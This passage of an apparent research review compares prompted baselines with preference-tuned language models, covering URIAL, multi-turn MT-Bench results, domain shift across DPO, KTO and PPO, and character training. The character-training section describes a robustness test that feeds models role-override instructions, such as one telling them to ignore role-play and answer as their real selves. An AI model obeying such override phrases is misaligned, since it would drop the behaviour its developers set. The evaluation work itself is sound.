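Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case for prompting in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first measured how much tuning changes a model's word choices. A tuned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, wrote an answer, and at each position they checked how highly the pretrained version ranked the token (a word or part of a word) that the tuned model had chosen. Across 1,000 examples, that token was the pretrained model's first choice 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. The largest differences were in words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and came mostly near the start of an answer. This suggested that a prompt could supply much of what tuning adds.

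Their method, URIAL, works as follows:

1. A system instruction tells the pretrained model that it will read conversations between a person and a helpful, honest assistant.
2. Three fixed questions follow, each with a carefully styled answer. One asks how to torture a friend who stole money, one how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and one about types of renewable energy.
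3. The answers greet the user and, where it suits the question, give a numbered list. They close with a short summary or a caution.
4. The user's question comes last, and the model continues the text in the same style.

The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so a developer can process it once and reuse the result.

Lin and colleagues tested the prompted baseline on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to the harmful ones. The results for Llama-2-7B show how much the measured advantage of tuning depends on the prompt. The tuned version averaged 4.47.

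| Prompt for the pretrained Llama-2-7B | Average score | Tuned model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction template, no examples | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Plainly written examples | 3.18 | 1.29 |
| Examples retrieved to match each question | 3.72 | 0.75 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.33 | 0.14 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.37 | 0.10 |

All of these are prompted baselines, but the tuned model's lead over the weakest is more than ten times its lead over the strongest.

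With stronger pretrained models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 with tuning, while Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 with tuning. The Mistral result isn't evidence about preference tuning, because Mistral-7B-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning. Llama-2-70B-chat did have preference tuning. URIAL's answers were also shorter, averaging 171 words against 258, which makes the Llama result more convincing because length doesn't explain the higher score. Still, a lead of 0.07 on a five-point scale is small. With another prompting method, *RIDE* (2025), a pretrained Mistral-7B also outscored its tuned version on three datasets, but that version was again the first Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is fairly weak.

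URIAL's system instruction also lets the model decline to answer some controversial topics, so using it unchanged as a baseline for political questions would partly test the effect of that permission.

### The second turn

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench. Each question in this test has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10.

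| Model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL beat the tuned version only for Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which had been in the original study. The tuned versions of the newer models did much better than URIAL. On the second turn, the tuned version won for every model. With URIAL, GPT-4-Base, the pretrained version of GPT-4, fell from 7.96 on the first turn to 5.04 on the second, while the tuned GPT-4 scored about the same on both, so its lead grew from one point to four.

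Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause is that URIAL's examples all end after one answer. In support of this, adding more single-exchange examples raised first-turn scores for a while but lowered second-turn scores, eventually below those of a model given no examples. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, and adding three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71. Together, these changes closed more than half of the gap to the tuned version's 7.73. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the same changes raised the score from 5.55 to 6.31, compared with 7.21 after tuning.

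They also fine-tuned models on the same kind of single-exchange examples that they put in the prompts. With Mistral-7B v0.2 and up to about 50 examples, fine-tuning and prompting did almost equally well on the first turn. On the second turn, fine-tuning improved with more examples and prompting got worse. This was supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, but it is direct evidence that training on single exchanges can carry over to longer conversations when prompting with the same kind of examples does not.

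This matters for personal conversations because people seldom explain a bereavement or a failing marriage fully in one message. The second message often corrects or adds to the first, and a model that greets the user again and produces another numbered list would probably seem not to be listening. If a tuned model beats a URIAL-style baseline in a long emotional conversation, it may therefore be because it keeps track of the conversation better, rather than because it responds better to distress. MT-Bench covers general tasks and stops after two turns, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be after ten messages about grief.

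The drop also applies to pretrained models with single-exchange examples. An assistant model with instructions in its prompt has already learned to hold a conversation. The prompted models in PRISM-X were of this kind. They did no worse against the generic model after the conversation than at the opening reply.

The settings for generating text can also affect the baseline's score. URIAL always chooses the most likely next token and penalises repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, compared with 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. Less suitable settings hurt the pretrained model badly but hardly affected the tuned one, so a careless choice of settings can look like an advantage of tuning.

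### Why prompting lost in PRISM-X

Much of the reason why prompting did worse than the generic model in PRISM-X is length. The prompted models' first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the tuned models. Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57. By that estimate, being 44 characters shorter should lower the odds by a factor of

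$$1.57^{-0.44} \approx 0.82$$

which is very close to the observed odds ratio of 0.80. When the researchers adjusted for length, prompting's disadvantage in opening choices and final rankings was no longer statistically significant. So the result is weak evidence that personal information in a prompt makes a reply worse, but it also gives no sign that the information helped.

The kind of information in the prompt seems to have mattered. Participants gave an average rating of 52 out of 100 to models with only demographic details and 59 to models that also had a written profile based on past choices. The generic model also averaged about 59. The researchers, however, describe the differences between their prompting variants as minimal and pool the variants. A model given only someone's age and job may make assumptions that don't fit the person. EVALUESTEER showed that models also have trouble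 finding the relevant facts in a long description of a user.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because no prompting variant matched personalised tuning, even with the 70-billion-parameter model. However, that model is also an open model from 2024.

### A prompt built from preference data

The comparison would be fairer if the prompt writer also had preference data. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) tried this in *Towards Spec Learning*, using 20 preference pairs per dataset. A language model proposes rules from these pairs to explain why people preferred the winning answers. The system merges similar rules, tests them on other pairs and ranks those that pass, and a model then turns them into a system prompt. They compared this method with DPO trained on about 1,000 pairs.

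The compiled prompt beat DPO on all seven datasets, with win rates from 53% to 83% depending on the dataset and on which model proposed the rules. Its win rate was 65% to 71% on replies to people seeking psychotherapy, the dataset most relevant to emotional conversations. This result suggests that a good prompt can express much of what makes such replies better.

The prompted model's results depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. In an earlier round, the researchers presented the rules either as a prose description of a character or as a numbered list. On the therapy data, the description won 60% of comparisons with DPO and the list won 11%. These figures come from 100 instructions and one model judge, but the difference is far too large to be chance. If the researchers had tried only the list, they would have concluded that tuning was vastly better than prompting.

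The choice of judge also affected the outcome, and all the judges were models rather than people. On Anthropic's general helpfulness data, the same kind of prompt won 29% of comparisons with a Gemma model as judge and 58% with GLM-5.1, the main judge. When the researchers checked GLM-5.1 against known preferences, it agreed with 60% to 70% of them. It also abstained on most of the therapy pairs, so the researchers needed a backup judge.

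Krishnan and colleagues expect prompts to work best when a few rules can summarise what people want, as in therapy replies or secure code. They warn that broad helpfulness data is hard to summarise this way and that DPO can learn patterns in it that the rules miss. PRISM, with its mix of recipes, religion and politics, looks more like the broad data. The researchers also tested each prompt on the dataset that supplied its rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well a prompt built from therapy replies would work on an unfamiliar subject.

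### Trained character against system prompts

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compares describing a character in a prompt with training it into the model. It covers 11 personas, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a deliberately malicious one, on three assistant models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. About ten first-person statements describe each persona. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with those statements in its prompt, and the small model answered without them. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. Finally, the small model wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in its new character and trained on those.

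To test how deep the character went, researchers gave the models 500 prompts that were not in the training data and added one of eight instructions to drop the act, such as an instruction to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the answer. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models usually stayed in character. Training is therefore useful if a developer wants the character to withstand users' attempts to remove it. The test doesn't show that users like the trained model more, and a user who asks a model to stop being sarcastic may well prefer the one that stops.

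A model judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also compared how coherent the answers were. It chose the trained model over the prompted one 89% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 57% for Gemma 3 4B, which is within about one standard error of a tie. Maiya and colleagues had the impression that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two when it played a character from a prompt. How much tuning helped thus depended on how well the underlying model could follow the prompt. The judge had also written the preferred answers for training, so it may have favoured its own style.

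In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models without a larger teacher. They wrote a description of an agent that is moderately cautious with money and other resources, and put it in the prompt of a frozen copy of each model. They then trained the model, without the description, to assign the same probabilities to its own answers as the prompted copy did. This compares two versions of one model that have the same information, one in its prompt and the other in its weights.

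The training situations were open-ended and included no menus of options with stated probabilities. On such menus, the two trained Gemma models roughly matched their prompted copies, while the two Qwen models did much worse than theirs. When the task was changed further, for instance by hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work or requiring the model to act through a software tool, the best trained Qwen models chose the appropriately cautious action in 90% and 95% of cases, more often than their own prompted copies did. So training can beat the prompt it came from when the task looks different, although these are the best of 12 versions for each model and the result didn't hold across both families. As a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

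### Newer and larger models

There seems to be no public test of this kind on the leading models of late 2026. Maiya's largest model has 8 billion parameters and Dhoot's has 31 billion. GPT-4-Base is the closest to a frontier model, but it dates from 2023, and Zhao and colleagues could test it only because OpenAI gave them special access. Companies rarely release the pretrained versions of their best models, so outsiders usually can't isolate the effect of the company's tuning.

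Larger models may be better at following a detailed prompt, which would make the baseline stronger, but some kinds of training could weaken it. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, made models' accuracy less sensitive to the persona in the prompt but could also make them worse at staying in character. Training that improves a model's reasoning can therefore make it a weaker prompted baseline for conversations that need a particular tone.

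The underlying model's knowledge of the language also matters. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that a model family adapted to Basque scored 2.98 with a bare prompt, 3.99 with URIAL and 4.57 after instruction tuning. URIAL came close to the tuned version on language and safety but was furthest behind on depth. If emotional subjects are similar, prompted advice might have the right tone but lack depth.

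### What a fair prompted baseline needs

The tuned and prompted versions should start from the same model. If that model is already an assistant, the tuned version should be trained on the additional preference data and the prompted version should get the best available prompt, with suitable generation settings for each. If it is a pretrained model, the prompt also has to make it act as an assistant.

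Researchers should put as much care into the prompt as into the training. They can write several versions, including one with no facts about the user, and choose between them using questions that aren't in the final test. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth URIAL example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.81, about two thirds of the way to the tuned version's score. But they had also used MT-Bench to choose the examples, and the improvement on another benchmark was smaller and less consistent.

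Optimising a prompt also affects whether tuning appears to keep its advantage on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose a tuned model scores 70 on familiar subjects and 65 on unfamiliar ones. Its lead over a weak prompt that scores 50 on both falls from 20 points to 15. Its lead over a prompt optimised for the familiar subjects, which scores 65 on those and 55 on the unfamiliar ones, rises from 5 points to 10. A subject should therefore count as unfamiliar only if it is absent from both the data used to write the prompt and the data used for tuning.

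Researchers need to check how long the answers actually are. The generic and pooled models in PRISM-X had the same instruction to write about 50 words, but the tuned models' first replies were still about 49 characters longer. Researchers can adjust the instructions until average lengths match, or correct for length in the analysis and report results with and without the correction, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more.

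Test conversations should be as long as the ones they are meant to represent. Judges can start by comparing first replies to the same message, which keeps the comparison fair, and then continue for enough turns to see whether a model handles more than the opening well. If the prompt contains example conversations, some of them should also continue past the first answer.

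## Training experiments that change the domain on purpose

Researchers who train their own models can choose which subjects the preference data covers and then test on a subject they left out. They can also keep earlier versions of each model to find at which stage of training a gain or loss occurred. Most published experiments of this kind use models as judges and test tasks such as summarising a text or answering a forum question.

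### From Reddit posts to news

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of improving one small model, LLaMA 7B. (This is not the Kirk who led PRISM.) The simplest was SFT on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The other two used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such summaries. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used it to train the SFT model further, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original SFT model. Best-of-16 sampling used it to pick one of 16 drafts written by the SFT model, without changing that model's weights.

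Best-of-16, RLHF and SFT all did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts when GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then SFT. Their scores fell by similar amounts, so the two methods that used preference judgements, best-of-16 and RLHF, kept roughly the same lead over SFT as on the familiar Reddit posts.

The reward model's accuracy helps explain why. It ordered 75.8% of Reddit pairs correctly and 71.6% of news pairs, but people also agree less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, compared with 70% for Reddit), so the reward model may not have become any worse at the task. SFT and best-of-16 lost the same amount on news, which suggests that the drafts got worse but the reward model chose among them about as well as before.

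The same researchers tested general instruction-following models on two unfamiliar test sets. One, AlpacaEval, collects instructions from several other datasets. The other contains requests with several steps, such as sorting a list of emotions into two categories and explaining each choice. On AlpacaEval, the SFT and RLHF models had similar generalisation gaps, but the RLHF model's win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 points. On the multi-step requests, RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT. Kirk and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may help more as the shift from the training data gets larger.

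The multi-step requests are new mainly in their difficulty, so this result is weak evidence about unfamiliar subjects. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) reused these test sets in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* and used embeddings to measure how similar each one was to the training instructions. The multi-step requests scored 0.150, higher than both the supposedly familiar test set (0.134) and AlpacaEval (0.079), so the "harder" shift was not a shift in topic.

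A small human check also raises doubts about the summarisation result. Two people labelled summaries of 25 texts for each combination of model and dataset. The table shows how often each model's summary beat the human-written one.

| Judge | Reddit: RLHF | Reddit: SFT | News: RLHF | News: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The tuned model's lead grew from zero to 16 points on news when GPT-4 judged, but shrank from 8 points to zero when people did. With so few texts, either change could be due to chance. GPT-4 and the human judges disagreed about how the lead changed even though GPT-4 agreed with individual human verdicts about 70% of the time, which is as often as people agree with one another.

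### The loss of variety

RLHF also made the models more repetitive. Kirk and colleagues measured this by having each model write 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They repeated the summarisation experiments with OPT, an older family of pretrained models. After RLHF, the largest OPT model they used, with 6.7 billion parameters, wrote almost the same summary each time it was given the same post. Its score for varied wording was 0.07, compared with 0.79 after SFT, and its score for varied meaning was 0.06, compared with 0.45.

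Its summaries of different posts still differed from one another about as much as the SFT model's. With LLaMA, RLHF also slightly reduced variety across posts. This tendency to produce one style or kind of content regardless of the prompt is called mode collapse.

Kirk and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, using weights from 0.01 to 1. Heavier penalties gave less variety and generally worse summaries. In theory, a heavier penalty brings the tuned model closer to the SFT model, which could recover some variety, so the training must not have reached the theoretical optimum.

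### Five kinds of preference tuning

Karouzos and colleagues extended this work to five preference-tuning methods and two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They kept the shift from Reddit posts to news and added shifts from engineering to cooking questions and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

| Method | What the model learns from | Type |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs of answers, compared through a fixed reference model | Offline |
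| Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) | Single answers labelled desirable or undesirable | Offline |
| Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Pairs of answers, while also imitating the winner; no reference model | Offline |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | Its own new answers, scored by a reward model | Online |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | Groups of its own new answers, each scored against the group's average | Online |

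PPO is the algorithm that Robert Kirk's team used for RLHF. GRPO is a simpler relative. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The model still learns from a prompt on which every answer scores badly, because the advantage depends only on score differences within the group.

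Offline methods lost much more on news than online methods did, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to offline training's fixed set of judged answers. If the winners in that set tend to sound like good Reddit summaries, every pass pushes the model further towards that style. In online training the answers change as the model changes, so the same few cues don't keep recurring.

The table shows results for Llama models that had SFT on Reddit data and then preference tuning on Reddit judgements. The scores are win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Each lead is a model's score minus the score of either the pretrained model (44.97 on Reddit, 15.96 on news) or the SFT model (59.57 on Reddit, 36.07 on news).

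| Method | Reddit | News | Gap | Lead over pretrained: Reddit, news | Lead over SFT: Reddit, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 44.9, 42.1 | 30.3, 22.0 |
| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 36.1, 35.1 | 21.5, 15.0 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 16.0, 19.3 | 1.4, −0.8 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 17.6, 42.8 | 3.0, 22.7 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −0.7, 43.7 | −15.3, 23.6 |

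DPO's gap is more than eight times GRPO's, mainly because DPO scored higher on Reddit. Of the 28 points by which their gaps differ, 27.3 come from DPO's higher score on Reddit and only 0.7 from its lower score on news, so the larger gap is weak evidence that DPO is brittle. PPO's gap is negative because PPO left the model worse at summarising Reddit posts than SFT alone had. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to forgetting, since PPO is known to be unstable.

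The results therefore support only part of the explanation. Offline training seems to teach habits that help only on Reddit, but with DPO those habits barely hurt performance on news. Based on this table, a developer who cares about both kinds of text would choose DPO over GRPO, even though DPO has a much larger gap. PPO's behaviour also varies between projects. Robert Kirk's PPO model outperformed SFT on both kinds of text, and its performance dropped about as much on news as SFT's did.

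### From win rates to a lead

The judge never compared these models with each other. To estimate what would happen in a direct comparison, one can use the Bradley-Terry model. If $w_t$ and $w_b$ are the tuned model's and the baseline's win rates against the human text, and $r_h$ is the reward of that text, then

$$\log\frac{w_t}{1-w_t} - \log\frac{w_b}{1-w_b} = (r_t - r_h) - (r_b - r_h) = r_t - r_b$$

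The human writer's reward cancels out of the difference in log-odds between two models' win rates, so a stronger human-written summary lowers both win rates without changing that difference. This matters because the human-written summaries changed along with the subject, from informal Reddit summaries to polished news highlights.

On news, the log-odds are 0.33 for DPO and −1.66 for the pretrained model, a difference of 1.99. On Reddit the difference is 2.38. If the formula held exactly, DPO would beat the pretrained model in 88% of direct comparisons on news and 92% on Reddit. DPO's advantage over SFT falls much more between Reddit and news, from 1.80 to 0.90 in log-odds, or from 86% to 71% in predicted win rate.

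These estimates are rough because the cancellation works for a single prompt, whereas the published win rates are averages over many. The direct comparisons on AlpacaEval also showed an improvement for RLHF that did not appear in the scores against reference answers.

### The same tuned model with two different baselines

DPO's lead over the pretrained model falls only slightly, but this result depends on using Llama, which, unlike OLMo, is very bad at summarising news before any further training. The clearest comparison comes from models that had SFT on both Reddit and news summaries, then DPO on Reddit judgements alone.

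| Training | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 44.97 | 15.96 | 41.78 | 39.14 |
| SFT on both | 61.56 | 57.31 | 41.50 | 40.40 |
| SFT on both, then DPO | 87.72 | 68.50 | 87.78 | 66.90 |

The two DPO models have nearly the same scores, but on unfamiliar material the lead over the pretrained model grows from 42.8 points to 52.5 for Llama and shrinks from 46.0 to 27.8 for OLMo. Whether preference tuning appears to help more or less on unfamiliar material therefore depends on which model is tested.

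The SFT row is more consistent. Training on news summaries gave Llama a much better starting point for news, and DPO then added 26.2 points on Reddit but only 11.2 on news. For OLMo, DPO added 46.3 points on Reddit and 26.5 on news. So when the baseline had already been trained on the new domain, Reddit judgements still helped on news, but by around half as much as on Reddit.

### Cooking and violence

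The questions about engineering and cooking come from two Reddit forums, and the models competed against answers that forum users had preferred. The gaps were close to zero, so Karouzos and colleagues describe helpfulness as largely unaffected by this shift. But DPO's lead over the pretrained model fell from at least six points on engineering questions to almost nothing on cooking questions. There, Llama with SFT and DPO on engineering data won 61.45% of comparisons, and the pretrained model won 61.37%.

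The DPO model hadn't become worse, but the pretrained model did better on cooking than on engineering, and the engineering judgements added nothing further. This is the reverse of the Llama news result, where DPO's score fell sharply but its lead over the pretrained model barely changed.

In the safety test, a moderation system checked the models' replies to harmful requests, and the score is the percentage it did not flag. KTO did well when applied directly to pretrained OLMo, without SFT first. After training on cybercrime, the model scored 74.52 on cybercrime and 76.49 on violence. Pretrained OLMo scored 35.94 and 48.22, so KTO's lead fell from 38.6 points on cybercrime to 28.3 on violence, even though its own score was higher on violence. With DPO in place of KTO, the lead fell from 19.3 points to 9.9.

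### Letting a larger model label the new domain

A developer who has prompts from the new domain, but no human judgements of the answers, can ask a stronger model to fill the gap. Karouzos and colleagues call this pseudo-labelling, and it worked as follows:

1. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the teacher, wrote three answers to each prompt from the new domain.
2. Every answer from the teacher became the winner of a pair, and the original human-written text became the loser.
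3. The small model went through SFT on the winners and then preference tuning on the pairs.

Nobody compared the answers before labelling them. The researchers later had GPT-5-nano judge 200 of these pairs, and it preferred the teacher's text in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs.

DPO's win rate rose from 58.09 to 78.50 on news and from 61.45 to 75.52 on cooking. To separate the effect of the teacher's skill from that of the new subject matter, the researchers also had the teacher label Reddit posts. DPO trained on those pairs reached 62.88 on news, so the better teacher added about 5 points and having it write about news added another 16. A tenth of the machine-labelled data worked almost as well as all of it, but that could still be tens of thousands of articles, since the news collection has 287,000.

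It's less clear that this is a success for preference tuning, because most of the benefit seems to come from copying a much larger model. Imitating the teacher's summaries, with no preference step, gave a score of 83.37 on news, nearly five points better than SFT followed by DPO. With OLMo and the safety data, adding DPO lowered the score on violence from 95.64 after SFT to 63.14. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop.

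The scoring also favours this kind of training. In every training pair the human text is the rejected one, and the test again compares the model's output with a human text. A model that learns to differ from human summaries in ways that GPT-5-nano rates highly will score well, whether or not readers would prefer the result. The method also needs prompts from the new subject, so it can't help with a subject that nobody anticipated.

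### One template for every article

Training on machine labels produced summaries that sound alike. In one set of examples, the models summarise articles about food fads, the Greek island of Kefalonia, and video technology in football. The model trained on machine labels begins all three summaries with "The article discusses" and then reports what the author advises, describes or cites. The DPO model trained on Reddit judgements opens each summary differently. It starts the one on food fads with a blunt opinion and the one on Kefalonia with a description of the island.

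Karouzos and colleagues found this template in about 10% of the machine-labelled model's summaries, close to the teacher's 10.5%, and in about 0.2% of human summaries. Their score for variety of meaning across 16 summaries of the same article was 0.46 for SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 for DPO on Reddit judgements and 0.07 for DPO on machine labels. GRPO kept more variety than DPO, scoring 0.35 with Reddit judgements and 0.25 with machine labels.

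Each summary is fluent and sensible, so a judge who reads one at a time can't notice the repetition, and the win rates don't reflect it. Someone who used the model every day would probably notice it within a week.

### A judge that knows about cooking

The ordinary judge sometimes missed a fault within a single answer. One cook asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The model tuned on engineering judgements answered that the vegetables stop the bird sticking and soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or catch fire. Models also trained on cooking answers produced answers about stock, gravy and flavour. The ordinary judge tended to accept both kinds of answer as helpful because both gave reasons.

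The researchers then gave the judge a second instruction, which said that an answer should be helpful, sound like a professional cook and avoid engineering jargon. The table gives the win rates on cooking questions under each instruction.

| Llama's training | Ordinary judge | Domain-aware judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering answers | 60.08 | 57.06 |
| SFT on engineering answers, then DPO on engineering judgements | 61.45 | 57.62 |
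| SFT on cooking answers | 64.94 | 61.45 |
| SFT and DPO on machine-labelled cooking data | 75.52 | 79.00 |

The models trained only on engineering lost three to four points, and the machine-labelled model gained 3.5. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the ordinary judge had missed part of the damage from the shift. The examples support this, but the scores have another possible explanation. The model trained on real cooking answers also lost 3.5 points, and those answers can't have taught it to write like an engineer. Home cooks on a forum may sound less professional than the teacher's formal prose, so the new instruction may have penalised casual writing as well as engineering talk.

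DPO's small lead over SFT changed little, from 1.4 points to 0.6. The new instruction lowered both models' scores by similar amounts, as one would expect if both had learned the same style from the same forum.

For each forum, three volunteers also judged 60 pairs of answers. They agreed with the ordinary judge 62% to 80% of the time and with one another 69% to 77%. The volunteers did not need to know anything about cooking or engineering to take part, so they may have overlooked the same faults.

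### Which methods hold up

Janiak and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) scored separate qualities instead of overall preference. They tuned an SFT version of LLaMA 7B with DPO, KTO, ORPO or PPO on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety data. Llama-3.1-70B then judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. These are the results for factuality, which they define as accuracy and completeness.

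| Method | Familiar instructions | AlpacaEval | Multi-step requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% |

DPO's lead over SFT grew from 2.5 points on familiar instructions to 5.7 on AlpacaEval and 9.2 on the multi-step requests. PPO led by 3.6 points on familiar instructions, but that lead disappeared on the other two sets. The news summaries showed nearly the opposite pattern, with the online methods gaining on SFT and DPO losing ground when the domain changed. Neither study justifies concluding that online or offline training generally holds up better when the domain changes.

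Length may account for some of DPO's success, because a longer answer is more likely to be complete. The judge rated DPO's AlpacaEval answers at least as concise as the reference only 25.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for SFT and 56.1% for PPO. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 78% of factuality verdicts but only 63% of conciseness verdicts.

The differences in safety were much larger. The next table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, first from the dataset used for safety training and then from two others.

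| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

KTO and PPO look about equally safe on familiar requests, but on DataAdvisor, KTO complied with a third of the requests and PPO with one in fifty. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have missed this difference. Best-of-16 did badly because it can only choose among the SFT model's drafts, and if the SFT model complies nine times out of ten, there may be no good draft among them.

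The SFT model had seen no safety data, so some of the tuned models' lead over it comes from the new data rather than the method. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much preference tuning adds to imitation. The four tuned models learned from the same data, which makes comparisons among them fairer, but their order changed with the underlying model. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2, DPO complied with 42% of the requests in each unfamiliar dataset, and KTO with 17% and 16%.

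### Personal and political subjects

None of these experiments tested models on conversations about a person's feelings or a political dispute. In the closest ones, Robert Kirk and colleagues trained OPT models only on posts from r/relationships, a Reddit forum for advice about partners and families, and tested them on posts from other forums. They also trained models on the more negative half of the posts and tested them on the more positive half. The SFT models' performance barely dropped in either case, but it dropped more on posts longer than those in training. In the largest models, RLHF stayed ahead of SFT on all three kinds of unfamiliar post.

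The shift from Reddit posts to news runs in the wrong direction to test whether tuning on everyday requests helps with painful ones. About 60% of the Reddit summarisation data comes from r/relationships, so the news articles are less personal than the training material. Summarising also takes less emotional sensitivity than replying, because a model can summarise a post about a divorce well without being able to reply well to the person who wrote it.

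The violence test has a similar limit. Its moderation system checks only for unsafe content, so a curt refusal scores the same as a kind and useful reply, though a frightened user would care a great deal about the difference. Only the studies with human participants, such as PRISM-X and the consensus experiments, measure what people prefer on such subjects.

The comparisons also leave out the baseline that many developers would use, a finished assistant with a carefully written prompt. A pretrained model that scores 15.96 on news might do much better with a few good examples in its prompt, as the pretrained models did with URIAL, and that would shrink DPO's 42-point lead.

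Finally, all the tuned models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In Robert Kirk's OPT experiments, the generalisation gap after RLHF narrowed as the models grew from 125 million parameters to 6.7 billion. If that trend continued, large assistants would lose less on unfamiliar subjects than these models did. Their baselines might lose less too, so we can't infer from it whether the lead would grow.

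## Emotional conversations and what wins people's votes

In PRISM-X, people who talked about their emotional wellbeing preferred the tuned models to the prompted one, although emotional wellbeing was not a domain in the preference data. Their votes show what they liked after a few minutes, but not whether the replies helped them. To judge that, we need to know which qualities won the votes and how those qualities affect people later.

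### Longer replies

Length, which largely explained why prompting lost, also helps to explain why tuning won. The tuned models' first replies had about 49 more characters than the generic model's. At 1.57 times the odds per extra 100 characters, that alone should give them an odds ratio of

$$1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25$$

Response length would account for most of the pooled model's lead at the opening turn, but less of the personalised model's. The regressions that Kirk and colleagues ran with and without length are consistent with this. All figures compare the tuned models with the generic one.

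| Measure | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted for length | Personalised | Personalised, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer, odds ratio | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Ranked best, odds ratio | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating out of 100, difference | +4.3 | +2.5 | +5.8 | +3.3 |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the adjustment reduces the pooled model's lead more, and therefore that learning about individuals adds something besides longer text. The larger reduction appears in the opening choice, where the pooled model's lead nearly disappears (1.02, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.16), but not in the final rankings, where both models end up at 1.19, or in the ratings, where each loses a little over 40% of its lead.

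The adjusted rankings and ratings are also harder to interpret, because they adjust for the length of the whole conversation. People may talk longer to a model they already like, giving it more chances to reply. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the preference it was meant to explain, a problem that doesn't affect first replies.

### Specific, agreeable and friendly

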